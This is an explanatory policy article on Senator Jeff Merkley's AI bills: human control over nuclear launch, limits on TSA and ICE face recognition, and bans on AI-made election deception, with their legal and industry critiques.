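# Jeff Merkley's approach to AI policy: civil liberties, human control and its critics

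## Merkley's AI bills and the requirement of human control over nuclear launch

Jeff Merkley, a Democratic US senator from Oregon, has backed several bills that would forbid particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI). They cover nuclear launch, face scanning by the federal government and the deception of voters. None has become law. Merkley has also called for a federal agency that would vet AI somewhat as the Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.

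Early in his career, Merkley worked at the Pentagon and then analyzed nuclear weapons policy at the Congressional Budget Office. He was speaker of the Oregon House of Representatives when he won his Senate seat in 2008. He sits on the Appropriations, Foreign Relations, Environment and Public Works, and Budget committees, and since 2025 he has been the senior Democrat on Budget. He does not sit on Armed Services, the committee that handles most bills on military AI.

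On November 3, 2026, Merkley won a fourth term, beating the Republican state senator David Brock Smith (Dole, 2026, *US Sen. Jeff Merkley wins reelection*). His party also did well, and Defense One was already writing about a Democratic Congress under the headline *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). If Democrats control the Senate when it meets in January 2027, Merkley moves from the minority to the majority and is next in line to chair the Budget Committee.

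The bill on nuclear launch is the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (S. 1394). Merkley had a smaller part in it than in the other main bills.

| Bill | Introduced | Merkley's role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 1394) | 2023 | Cosponsor | Died in committee |
| Traveler Privacy Protection Act | 2023, again in 2025 | Sponsor | Not enacted |
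| FAIR Elections Act | 2024 | Sponsor | Not enacted |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | 2026 | Co-led | Not enacted |

### How a Senate bill advances

The senator who introduces and leads a bill is its sponsor, and colleagues who add their names in support are cosponsors. A cosponsor may have helped write the bill or may only have agreed to sign, so the label alone is weak evidence of how much work a senator did.

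The Senate then refers the bill to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee can amend the bill in a session called a markup and report it to the full Senate, but it usually takes no action. On the floor, a minority can keep a bill from coming to a vote unless 60 senators agree to limit debate, a step called cloture. A bill that has not passed when the two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced to be considered again.

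Senators with a small bill look for a large one to attach it to. For military matters, that is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy. Congress treats the NDAA as a bill it has to pass. It has become law despite a presidential veto six times since fiscal year 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In July 2026 Axios, in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, called it the most likely place for any limits on military AI.

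### What S. 1394 would have done

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced S. 1394 on May 1, 2023, with Elizabeth Warren, Merkley and Bernie Sanders as cosponsors. The Senate referred it to Armed Services, and it went no further. Some websites say that the bill passed. It did not: AGORA, in its entry for the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), classes it as defunct. (AGORA is a database of AI laws and policy documents.)

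Several of the bill's nine opening findings restate positions the US government already held. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A State Department declaration of February 2023 urged other countries to do the same. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the United States affirm the policy publicly and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Other findings make a legal and moral case, drawing on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Pentagon's manual on the law of war and a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic. The bill then gives a "sense of Congress", a statement without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

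The binding part is one short section. It bars the use of federal money, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control for either of two purposes:

- launching a nuclear weapon
- selecting or engaging targets in order to launch one

The bill depends on two definitions. It takes the first from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The bill itself defines meaningful human control of such a system as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use.

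The bill's first definition adopts the directive's wording as it stands on the day of enactment, a detail that has become more important since 2023. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive before that day, the new wording would become part of the law, but later changes would not affect the ban.

The bill would still have let the military use AI to watch for incoming missiles, sort intelligence and draw up options. The military could also have built and tested an autonomous launch system, because the ban covered only money spent on using one. The ban did not cover autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads. Within that scope, it had no exceptions or waiver, and it applied both to a first strike and to retaliation after a nuclear attack.

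### Two systems, one of them covered

An officer could switch on a system that infers from satellite and radar data that an attack is under way, picks targets and fires, with nobody involved after that. This is an autonomous weapons system because it can select and engage targets without further intervention. It lacks meaningful human control because no person controls the targets or the timing. The bill therefore forbids spending money to use it for either launching or targeting.

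The ban would not apply to a system with the same sensors and software but no power to fire. Such a system would display a message reporting an attack, recommending targets and advising launch within six minutes. An officer would read the message and pass it up, the president would give the order, and a crew would carry it out. Because the system selects targets but cannot engage them, it is not an autonomous weapons system under the directive's definition. The bill tests for meaningful human control only once a system has met that definition, so the quality of the human decision would not be considered.

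The bill bars using an autonomous weapons system to select *or* engage targets. A system counts as autonomous under the bill only if it can do both, so the ban doesn't cover a machine that can only select targets, though the word "or" might suggest it does.

A third design, in which the machine would fire unless an officer cancelled within ninety seconds, falls between these two. It fits the first definition because it can engage without further intervention. S. 1394 leaves open whether a power to cancel amounts to "control" of the time and manner of use, and lawyers could argue it either way.

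### Policy already requires a human

The most obvious complaint about the bill is that it would forbid something nobody in the US government proposes to do. The bill's own findings support this complaint, and Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, also say that current policy appears to rule out autonomy in nuclear command.

Supporters answer that an administration can change a policy on its own, but only Congress can repeal a statute. That point was fairly abstract in 2023 and is less so now. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) recounts what happened to the Pentagon's rules in the first half of 2026. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the department punished the AI company Anthropic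 for refusing to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On June 5, President Trump signed a memorandum that, among other things, directs the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

These steps show how quickly an administration can reopen policies related to the rule on nuclear launch, but as Liang describes them, none changed that rule, so they are not evidence that it is eroding. A bill that takes its key definition from Directive 3000.09 could still be affected if the directive is rewritten.

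### The president's powers as commander in chief

Whether Congress has the power to require human control over nuclear launch is a harder question. Law professors Deeks and Waxman, who have both served in government, lay out the arguments on each side without predicting which side would prevail.

One argument against the bill is that it interferes with the president's authority over tactics. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, which on a broad reading means that only he can decide how to fight. The Supreme Court wrote in *Fleming v. Page* that he may employ the forces "in the manner he may deem most effectual". Administrations of both parties have relied on this reading, for example to oppose limits on moving detainees out of Guantanamo. Defenders of the bill reply that it sets policy for a type of weapon and does not dictate battlefield decisions. They argue that if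 Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, it can also set general conditions on its use.

There is little precedent for that reply. Deeks and Waxman found a single case in which Congress restricted by statute how a president could use an existing weapon. That statute covered anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed the restriction before it had changed anything. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 supports the defenders slightly more. It placed nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian commission, and the president had to direct their transfer to the military. Deeks and Waxman think claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics are often overstated, though nobody knows exactly where that power ends.

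The other argument is about delegation. Government lawyers have maintained since at least 1860 that the president chooses who performs which military duty. Deeks and Waxman think the executive branch would very likely apply this argument to S. 1394, and they see no logical need for the president to choose a person. Supporters can argue that the ban protects the president's command by keeping a machine from making his decision for him.

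Whether Congress can stop the president from delegating a launch decision depends largely on the source of his authority. If he launches under powers that a statute gives him, Congress can forbid him to delegate the decision, as the Justice Department conceded in a 1981 opinion. If he acts on his own constitutional power to defend the country against attack, his claim to delegate is stronger. This is a problem for the bill, because an automatic launch system would be most tempting in a sudden attack with only minutes to respond.

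Deeks and Waxman suggest putting the ban on firmer legal ground by forbidding spending on the *development* of an autonomous launch system, since Congress clearly has the authority to decide what belongs in the arsenal. They also point out that once such a system exists, it would be hard to confine its autonomous mode to the rare emergencies in which a president might lawfully override the ban. Their prohibition would be broader than S. 1394, which would have allowed the military to build and test such a system but not use it.

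Even an enacted ban might not settle the dispute. They expected that a president could sign it with a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief and add that he had no plans for autonomous launch.

### When the human only approves

The recommending system in the example above raises a different worry. An officer who has six minutes, one recommendation on the screen and no independent way to check it may do little more than approve it. The law would treat this as a human decision even though the machine had, in substance, made it.

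S. 1394 only partly addresses its critics' concern. Its definition of meaningful human control is demanding, and a person who cannot influence the choice of targets or the timing of use would not clearly meet it. But the definition does not apply to systems that only make recommendations. The critics are right about this gap in the bill as written, and it matters because advising is a much more plausible role for AI in nuclear command than launching weapons by itself.

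Two drafts from 2026 address the problem more directly, though for weapons in general. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, would require that commanders be able to exercise "informed human agency". They would need training, enough information about the system's decision logic to oversee it, and regular tests of their ability to identify targets by hand. Qualifiers weaken these requirements. The design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and "when appropriate given system design" appears four times in the central provisions, so a designer could cite this language to defend a system too fast to supervise.

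The House draft, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, is more direct. Axios reported in July that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs had introduced it. For its first five years, it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, which would give them a basis for their decisions. Missile defense would be exempt.

### The idea returns in 2026

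The dispute over the Pentagon's AI policies led Senate Democrats to write several bills. In March, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the military from using AI to deploy nuclear weapons and from using autonomous weapons to kill without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". On June 2, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which covers a wider class of "high-consequence" uses, including nuclear command, lethal targeting and cyber operations. Adam Schiff of California offered a separate proposal, and Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

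Unlike S. 1394, the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills allow exceptions to their limits. Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive her limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". Gillibrand would let senior officials approve high-consequence uses if they notify Congress, but would require a joint resolution of Congress before the military fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* collected reactions to the two bills. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, objected that "appropriate" judgment has no definition and that the officials giving approval would be enthusiasts for the technology. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions very strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". John Ramming Chappell of the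 Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred an affirmative vote of Congress to a waiver, which favors Gillibrand's rule for fully autonomous weapons.

On June 8, two senior Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, introduced the proposal that advanced furthest. The Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted it into the base text of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, along with large parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, and the committee approved the NDAA on June 10 by 18 votes to 9.

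The committee's text, as Liang quotes it, categorically prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It is broader than S. 1394 in that it applies to the decision itself, so the government could not avoid it by arguing that a system is not an autonomous weapon. But it does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, whereas S. 1394 did so for autonomous systems and Gillibrand also proposed such a ban. Under both the committee's text and S. 1394, a machine that recommends a launch to an officer probably remains lawful, as long as a person makes the decision.

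The committee was much more permissive about autonomy in other weapons. Its text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology while keeping the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09. It makes that vague phrase more specific by requiring systems to allow supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control and keep records of how they chose targets. Bloomberg Law, in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), noted that the draft would also ban using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, although Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do much of the testing.

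### Where the defense bill stands

The NDAA then stalled in the Senate, where a July 14 motion to take up the chamber's version, S. 4784, won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats had blocked it over the war in Iran, as Lee (2026) explained in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212, under a rule that tied it to the SAVE America Act, a contested bill on voter identification. The House committee's draft had contained much less on military AI. It required the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind and left the details to the department.

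The last Senate action listed on LegiScan's page for the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is another motion to take up the bill, on July 27. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing two separate texts. No report of a final text or of enactment had appeared by early December. This is later than usual. Since fiscal 1977, the act has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, which this time would have been mid-November. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, both versions will expire, along with the nuclear provision.

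Neither Liang nor Responsible Statecraft mentions Merkley among the senators behind the 2026 bills, and the draft of Kelly's bill lists only Kelly. Cosponsors can sign on later, so Merkley may have joined one of the bills since. On the available evidence, his record on autonomous weapons rests on his cosponsorship of S. 1394.

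## Limits on face scanning by the federal government

Merkley has led much more work on face scanning than on autonomous weapons. He sponsored two bills on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens airline passengers. Between those bills, he tried to add limits to an aviation law. In February 2026 he co-led a bill aimed at immigration agents.

### What happens at the checkpoint

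At many airports, a machine called CAT-2 now checks whether travelers match their IDs, which TSA officers did by eye for years. It reads the ID, photographs the traveler, compares the two pictures and looks up the traveler's flight and screening status. A traveler who matches goes on to security without showing a boarding pass. The American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), in its *Action Alert* (2025), counted 2,162 of these machines at 263 airports in July 2025. TSA plans to have them at more than 430 airports.

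CAT-2 does 1:1 matching, which compares a live image with the photograph on the traveler's document and can only determine whether they show the same person. In 1:N identification, the software compares the live image with pictures the government already holds. TSA uses this for Touchless ID, which lets PreCheck members who sign up pass without taking out a document. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026) reports that Touchless ID had reached 65 airports by November 2026.

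The difference matters because 1:1 matching needs no database, so TSA can delete the photo as soon as it has a result. The government could connect other cameras to the database that 1:N identification requires.

As of November 29, 2026, travelers could still refuse the scan and ask an officer to check their ID instead. Miller (2026) wrote that day in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* that refusing would almost certainly have no major repercussions.

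### How often the machine is wrong

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, reported that its face-matching systems were more than 99% accurate in tests. Among demographic groups, accuracy was lowest for volunteers who identified as Black, at 98%, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

Two trade groups for companies that make face-scanning systems, SIA and IBIA (2025), say that TSA uses them on 2.5 million travelers a day. If 1% of those travelers failed to match their own ID, the machines would wrongly reject 25,000 people a day. The true number is probably lower, because DHS reported accuracy above 99% and 2.5 million is close to everyone who flies on an ordinary day, including people who refuse the scan. At 98% accuracy, about 20 in every 1,000 travelers would fail, at least twice the overall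 rate. When a scan fails, an officer can compare the face and the ID by eye, so an error usually causes a short delay and perhaps some suspicion.

The opposite error lets someone through on another person's ID. TSA's systems make this error less than 0.001% of the time, or fewer than once in 100,000 attempts, according to test figures in Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*. That rate applies only to impostors, and nobody knows how many there are, so multiplying it by the total number of passengers would not show how many get through.

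The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) distrusts the accuracy claims. In a July 2025 letter to the Senate, the ACLU and three other groups cited a 2022 DHS study in which the median system missed its accuracy threshold for people with darker skin. Some systems showed a 10% gap between skin tones. But the study covered a range of systems, so its results don't measure TSA's error rate.

### Merkley's argument

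Merkley argues that the TSA will make today's optional face scan compulsory, and that the program is "a precursor to a full-blown national surveillance state". He became interested in the program when he refused a scan at Reagan National Airport near Washington and some security workers pushed back. He told the New York Times, in *Senators Seek to Curb Facial Recognition at Airports, Citing Privacy Concerns*, that after he complained, the airport put up a small card saying the scan was optional, next to an iPad telling people to follow instructions. "They're afraid of getting arrested," he said of other passengers. As a state legislator, he had tried to curb red-light cameras and cellphone tracking.

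Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. David Pekoske, then head of TSA, said in March 2023 that eventually "we will require biometrics across the board". A year later, TSA opposed an attempt to write its own opt-out policy into law, according to two people cited in Politico's *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*. TSA would have had less reason to object if it meant to keep the scan optional. But Pekoske has since left, and TSA has not made the scan compulsory.

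In 2024 Merkley and other senators warned that once Americans were used to face scans at airports, the government could extend them to places such as parks, as Skift (2024) reported. TSA says it keeps no photographs after a match, except in limited testing, and will not use the technology for surveillance or law enforcement. The trade groups add that the checkpoint machines only verify who someone is. That is true of CAT-2, but Touchless ID uses stored images. The ACLU responds that TSA's safeguards are only policies, which the agency can change quickly.

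An audit gave Merkley some support on this last point. In November 2024, a group of 12 senators led by Merkley and including Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the DHS inspector general to examine the program. The audit began early in 2025, and a summary published in September 2026 reported a "significant weakness" in the protection of passenger data. Cope and Ladun (2026) note in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the details are secret. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* that a vendor could extract images of passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge. The audit found poor security, not government surveillance, but it weakens the claim that TSA's internal rules are protection enough.

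### A ban, a freeze and a choice

Merkley's demands shrank with each attempt. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2023 (S. 3361), which he introduced with Louisiana Republican John Kennedy and others, would have banned TSA from using face recognition unless Congress explicitly allowed it. According to his office's announcement, *In Midst of Busy Travel Season, Merkley, Kennedy, Colleagues Sound Alarm*, the bill would have stopped any expansion immediately and given TSA three months to end the program and delete its face data.

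In spring 2024 Merkley and Kennedy tried to amend a must-pass bill to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. Their amendment would have blocked new scanners until 2027 and required TSA to tell passengers clearly that they could refuse a scan. The U.S. Travel Association, an industry group, said that without expansion passengers would wait an extra 120 million hours a year. At 2.5 million passengers a day, that is nearly eight minutes per passenger, which seems high for an ID check. Merkley replied that his amendment was "just freezing in place what's there right now".

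Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, listed the amendment among those that should get a vote, but the Senate passed the aviation bill without voting on it. Merkley said afterward that the negotiations had convinced him TSA's goal was to make the scan mandatory.

Merkley introduced the current bill, S. 1691, on May 8, 2025. Its cosponsors were Kennedy, the Republicans Roger Marshall and Steve Daines, and the Democrats Edward Markey and Chris Van Hollen.

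### What S. 1691 would require

The *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* bars TSA from collecting or processing a passenger's biometric information through face recognition "for any purpose", except as the bill allows. It sets different rules for two groups of passengers.

TSA could scan the faces of members of trusted traveler programs, such as PreCheck and Global Entry, at the checkpoint unless they opted out. When members enrolled and renewed, TSA would have to explain how it uses their data. At the checkpoint, it would have to remind them with signs and spoken announcements that they could opt out.

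TSA would check everyone else's ID without collecting biometric data unless they opted in to a scan, and they would have to opt in each time. Joining a line, entering the checkpoint or accepting general terms of service would not count as consent.

Neither group could face extra screening or worse treatment for going without a scan. The bill also limits what TSA can do with the data:

- TSA must delete data from 1:1 matching once it has verified the passenger's identity, and data from 1:N identification within 24 hours of the scheduled departure.
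- It may not share the data outside the agency, and may compare a face only with the passenger's own ID, except as needed to run a trusted traveler program.
- It may keep trusted travelers' images for up to 90 days to test the software, in a separate area and with notice.
- It may not use face recognition to track or identify passengers beyond the checkpoint.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would study each year whether the scans improve security, save money or help passengers. It would also report error rates and any bias by age, race, ethnicity and sex.

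The bill is ambiguous about passengers without acceptable ID. One clause says that the opt-in "does not apply" to them, which could mean that TSA may scan them without consent or that it may not scan them at all. The bill also creates no private right of action, so a passenger whom TSA scanned against their wishes could not sue under it.

### One passenger under three sets of rules

Take a woman with a driver's license and no PreCheck membership, at an airport with CAT-2 machines.

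| | TSA's present practice | 2023 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says nothing | The camera takes her picture | An officer compares her face with her license | An officer compares her face with her license |
| She wants a scan | She gets one | No scan available | She gets one after giving express consent |
| She refuses a scan | An officer checks her license, under TSA policy | No scan to refuse | An officer checks her license, as the law requires |
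| Her photograph | TSA says it deletes it after a match, except in limited testing | TSA never takes one | TSA must delete it once it has verified her identity |

The 2025 bill would change present practice most for passengers who say nothing, and there are probably many of them. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, collected 420 accounts from travelers. In 99% of them, nobody had told the traveler about the right to refuse, and half did not report seeing a sign, according to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, in *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). Two-thirds of those who refused had some trouble. Travelers sent in these accounts themselves, and people with a complaint are more likely to write, so the true rates may be lower.

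### The industry's objections

Airlines, airports and travel companies wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 28, 2025, two days before it was due to consider the bill. In the letter, quoted by Reuters in *US airlines oppose new limits on facial recognition at airport checkpoints*, they said the bill could "increase wait times considerably" at every checkpoint, would keep 75% of TSA's budget tied to staff instead of technology, and would be "a step backward for our national security". The airport executives warned members about the crowds expected for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics.

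The ACLU and its allies, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), answered the next day. They pointed out that anyone who wanted a scan could still have one, and that the bill did not regulate airlines or Customs and Border Protection (CBP). They argued that the bottleneck is bag screening. Their evidence was "common experience", and the parts of the industry's letter that Reuters quoted had no measurements either. The bill orders a Government Accountability Office report that would help settle the question of delays.

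The industry has a point about cost, since officers who check IDs by hand need salaries. The union for 47,000 TSA officers backs the bill and says the scans have no demonstrated security benefit. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, because the union's members could lose work to the machines that SIA's and IBIA's members sell.

The security objection is weaker than it looks. AAAE says that automated checks catch more fraudulent documents than officers do, but S. 1691 would still let TSA use machines to authenticate IDs. AAAE also notes that CBP's face matching has caught more than 2,200 impostors since 2018, but those people were entering the country, and the bill does not cover CBP. At a TSA checkpoint, someone carrying another person's genuine passport can already refuse the scan and have an officer check it instead. An opt-in rule would make this easier, but only a compulsory scan would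 stop it, so the security argument leads to the compulsory scan that Merkley says is coming.

The best objection came from SIA and IBIA. The bill requires "equal ability" to choose either method and forbids "less favorable" treatment, but defines neither term. If checking an ID by hand takes longer, a passenger who refuses the scan could claim worse treatment. TSA might then have to slow down the scan line or set up separate lines, and the groups feared that the bill could become a ban in practice. The ACLU says in its letter that the bill is not a ban, but does not address this problem. Congress could probably fix it by adding a sentence saying that an ordinary difference in processing time is not unfavorable treatment.

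### Why the committee did not vote

Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, pulled the bill and a substitute version from the meeting on July 30, 2025. Bloomberg Government reported in *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025) that he said some members had questions and work on the bill would continue. The same day, AAAE told its members in an *Airport Alert* that its coalition had asked for the delay and had been "successful today".

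Republican aides alleged that TSA had worked with the airlines to stop the bill, according to Biometric Update. When reporters asked Kennedy whether the agency was raising concerns behind the scenes, he said, "The short answer is yes; the long answer is hell yes."

Merkley promised to keep pushing for a committee vote, and AAAE expected the bill to return that fall, perhaps within a larger TSA bill. But as of September 2026, LegiScan's page for *US SB1691* showed no action after May 2025. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Meanwhile, TSA has kept expanding its use of biometrics and was adding automated biometric gates in September 2026, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Lu-Hai Liang, 2026).

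### The ICE Out of Our Faces Act

The February 2026 bill is much stricter. Merkley and Ron Wyden, Oregon's other senator, led it with Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington. Its main targets are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and CBP, both part of DHS. It would ban them from using face recognition or other biometric identification systems and require the deletion of all data collected for such systems. Individuals and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties, so this bill does include a private right of action.

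The sponsors were responding to reports that ICE agents were photographing people on the street, using face recognition to obtain their personal information without consent, and intimidating people who protested. Merkley's office made these accusations in *Merkley, Wyden Lead the Charge to Limit DHS' Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, where Merkley referred to "Trump's lawless federal agents".

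A serious argument against a complete ban is that agents who stop someone without ID have to establish who that person is, and a quick face search might clear a citizen who would otherwise wait in custody. But a false match could put a citizen in custody. A narrower law could allow searches only after a lawful arrest, or require a second form of proof before agents acted on a match.

### Consent in one place, a ban in another

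Merkley's two current bills treat the same technology very differently, largely because the settings differ. An airline passenger expects an ID check, carries a document and can have an officer check it instead of a camera. When an armed agent stops someone on the street, that person is in no position to refuse, and the agent can take the photograph before asking, so consent would offer little protection. The agent also has no document to compare the face with, so the software has to search a database for a match, which is called 1:N identification.

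Politics explains some of it too. Merkley first sought a ban at airports as well, saying in 2023 that "no government should be trusted with this power". He settled for requiring consent after that bill and the 2024 amendment failed. The airport bill has three Republican cosponsors, while the senators behind the immigration bill are all Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent.

The distinction is hardest to defend at the border. CBP also checks passengers arriving at airports, a setting much closer to a TSA checkpoint than to a street stop. A ban on all face recognition by CBP would end the matching that AAAE credits with catching 2,200 impostors. It would also stop CBP from using face recognition in Global Entry, which travelers choose to join and which Merkley's airport bill treats as a trusted program. If consent is enough to allow face scans by TSA, it should arguably be enough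 for Global Entry.

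## Protecting voters from AI deception and faulty voter purges

Merkley's election bill would ban certain AI-made lies about voting and limit the data governments can use to remove people from the voter rolls. He introduced the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2024* (S. 4714) in July 2024 and a second version, the *FAIR Elections Act of 2026* (S. 4774), in June 2026. Both versions had the same four Democratic cosponsors: Alex Padilla, Mazie Hirono, Sheldon Whitehouse and Peter Welch.

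Democracy Docket's *Democrats unveil plan to protect elections from Trump, AI* explains why the bill covers both AI deception and voter purges. In 2024, Merkley's staff read reports that activist groups were pressing officials to cancel hundreds of thousands of voter registrations based on dubious data. Around the same time, internet trolls were harassing people, including election workers, with deepfakes, realistic AI-made fakes of real people.

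The 2026 version keeps the earlier text almost unchanged and adds three provisions. It bans the federal government from matching its data with state records to check voters' eligibility, lets individuals sue over violations of that ban, and orders a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Merkley's office thinks the bill is unlikely to pass until Democrats control Congress.

### What the media ban covers

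The ban applies to text, images, audio and video. A violation has four elements:

- Machine learning, another AI technique or a similarly complex computational process produced the material.
- The material contains materially false information about the time, place or manner of a federal election or about who may vote in it, or it falsely depicts an election official. Poll workers, volunteers and authorized observers count as officials.
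- The person distributing it knows that the information or depiction is materially false.
- That person intends harm. For a lie about voting rules, the purpose must be to impede or prevent someone from voting. For a fake of an official, it must be to intimidate or harass an official or to deter someone from voting.

The bill's text requires intent, so someone who passes on a false polling date in good faith does not break this rule, and neither does someone who fakes a video of a county clerk as a harmless joke. Senator Merkley's office describes the bill more broadly in *Merkley, Padilla Lead Effort to Fight Back Against Voter Suppression*, as "banning deepfakes of election officials and workers".

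News organizations may show the banned material if they make clear that it is false. The exemption covers newspapers, magazines and websites that routinely carry general news and commentary, but for broadcasters and streaming services it covers only genuine news programs.

Only the US attorney general can enforce the ban, by asking a federal court to declare conduct illegal or order someone to stop. The bill provides for no fines, damages or criminal penalties. A court order could halt a weeklong text-message campaign, but it would do little about a robocall sent the night before an election.

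### Three examples

Suppose an election is on Tuesday. A political operative uses an AI voice to record a message saying the county has moved voting to Wednesday, then sends it to the other party's supporters so that they miss the election. This meets all four elements, and the attorney general could sue.

The bill does not apply if the operative reads the same script into a phone himself, because no AI produced the recording, even though the lie, the purpose and the victims are the same. Similarly, the bill covers a text message written by a chatbot but not one he wrote himself.

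A comedian then posts an AI parody in which a Senate candidate promises to abolish weekends. The bill does not cover this either, even if viewers believe it, because the parody contains nothing about voting rules and the candidate is not an election official. The answer is less certain if the candidate is a secretary of state who oversees elections. The parody would then depict an election official, so whether the bill applies would depend on whether the comedian meant to harass her or deter voters.

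The bill does not clearly cover some of the real cases that Merkley's office cites. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, robocalls using an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice suggested that voters stay home and save their vote for November. Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception* says the bill would make such conduct easier to stop. But Biden was not an election official, so faking his voice would not by itself violate the bill. The government would have to argue that the suggestion to "save" a vote was false information about voting rules, because it implied that primary voters could not vote again in November. That argument is plausible, but a court might reject it.

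The office's *Summary of The Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* also mentions deepfakes of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump, which the bill does not cover. In *Merkley, Padilla Lead New Legislation to Protect U.S. Elections* (2024), the office cited Texas robocalls from 2020 that gave the wrong election day, but did not say that AI made them. If a person recorded those calls, the bill would not have covered them.

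### The free speech objection

The First Amendment protects much false speech. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

The most detailed criticism of a federal election-deepfake bill concerns Senator Amy Klobuchar's S. 2770, not Merkley's bill. S. 2770, since succeeded by S. 1213, would have banned deceptive AI media about candidates. In May 2024, six groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, signed TechFreedom's letter against it, *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024). Only some of the letter's objections apply to Merkley's bill, which is narrower.

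| Objection to S. 2770 | Does it apply to Merkley's bill? |
|---|---|
| It bans some messages that are true in substance, such as an AI voice reading a candidate's own written words | Largely no, because the information or depiction must be materially false |
| It covers messages between friends and family | Only if the sender knows the message is false and has the required intent |
| It applies long before an election | Yes, the ban has no time limit |
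| It ignores equally deceptive media made without AI | Yes |
| Little evidence shows that AI fakes threaten elections | Partly, though Merkley's bill targets direct attempts to stop people voting |
| It restrains speech in advance | Partly, because the only remedy is a court order |
| True speech can correct false speech | Less so, because a voter may learn the right date too late |

The letter quotes Justice Brandeis's view that more speech is the remedy "if there be time". A voter who hears a false election date on Monday night has very little time to hear a correction. Election officials can also say with authority when the polls open, whereas voters and campaigns can argue for months about what a candidate believes. The concern about advance restraint is more serious, because a judge could issue a temporary order before fully examining the evidence. Any order should therefore cover only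 the specific false statement.

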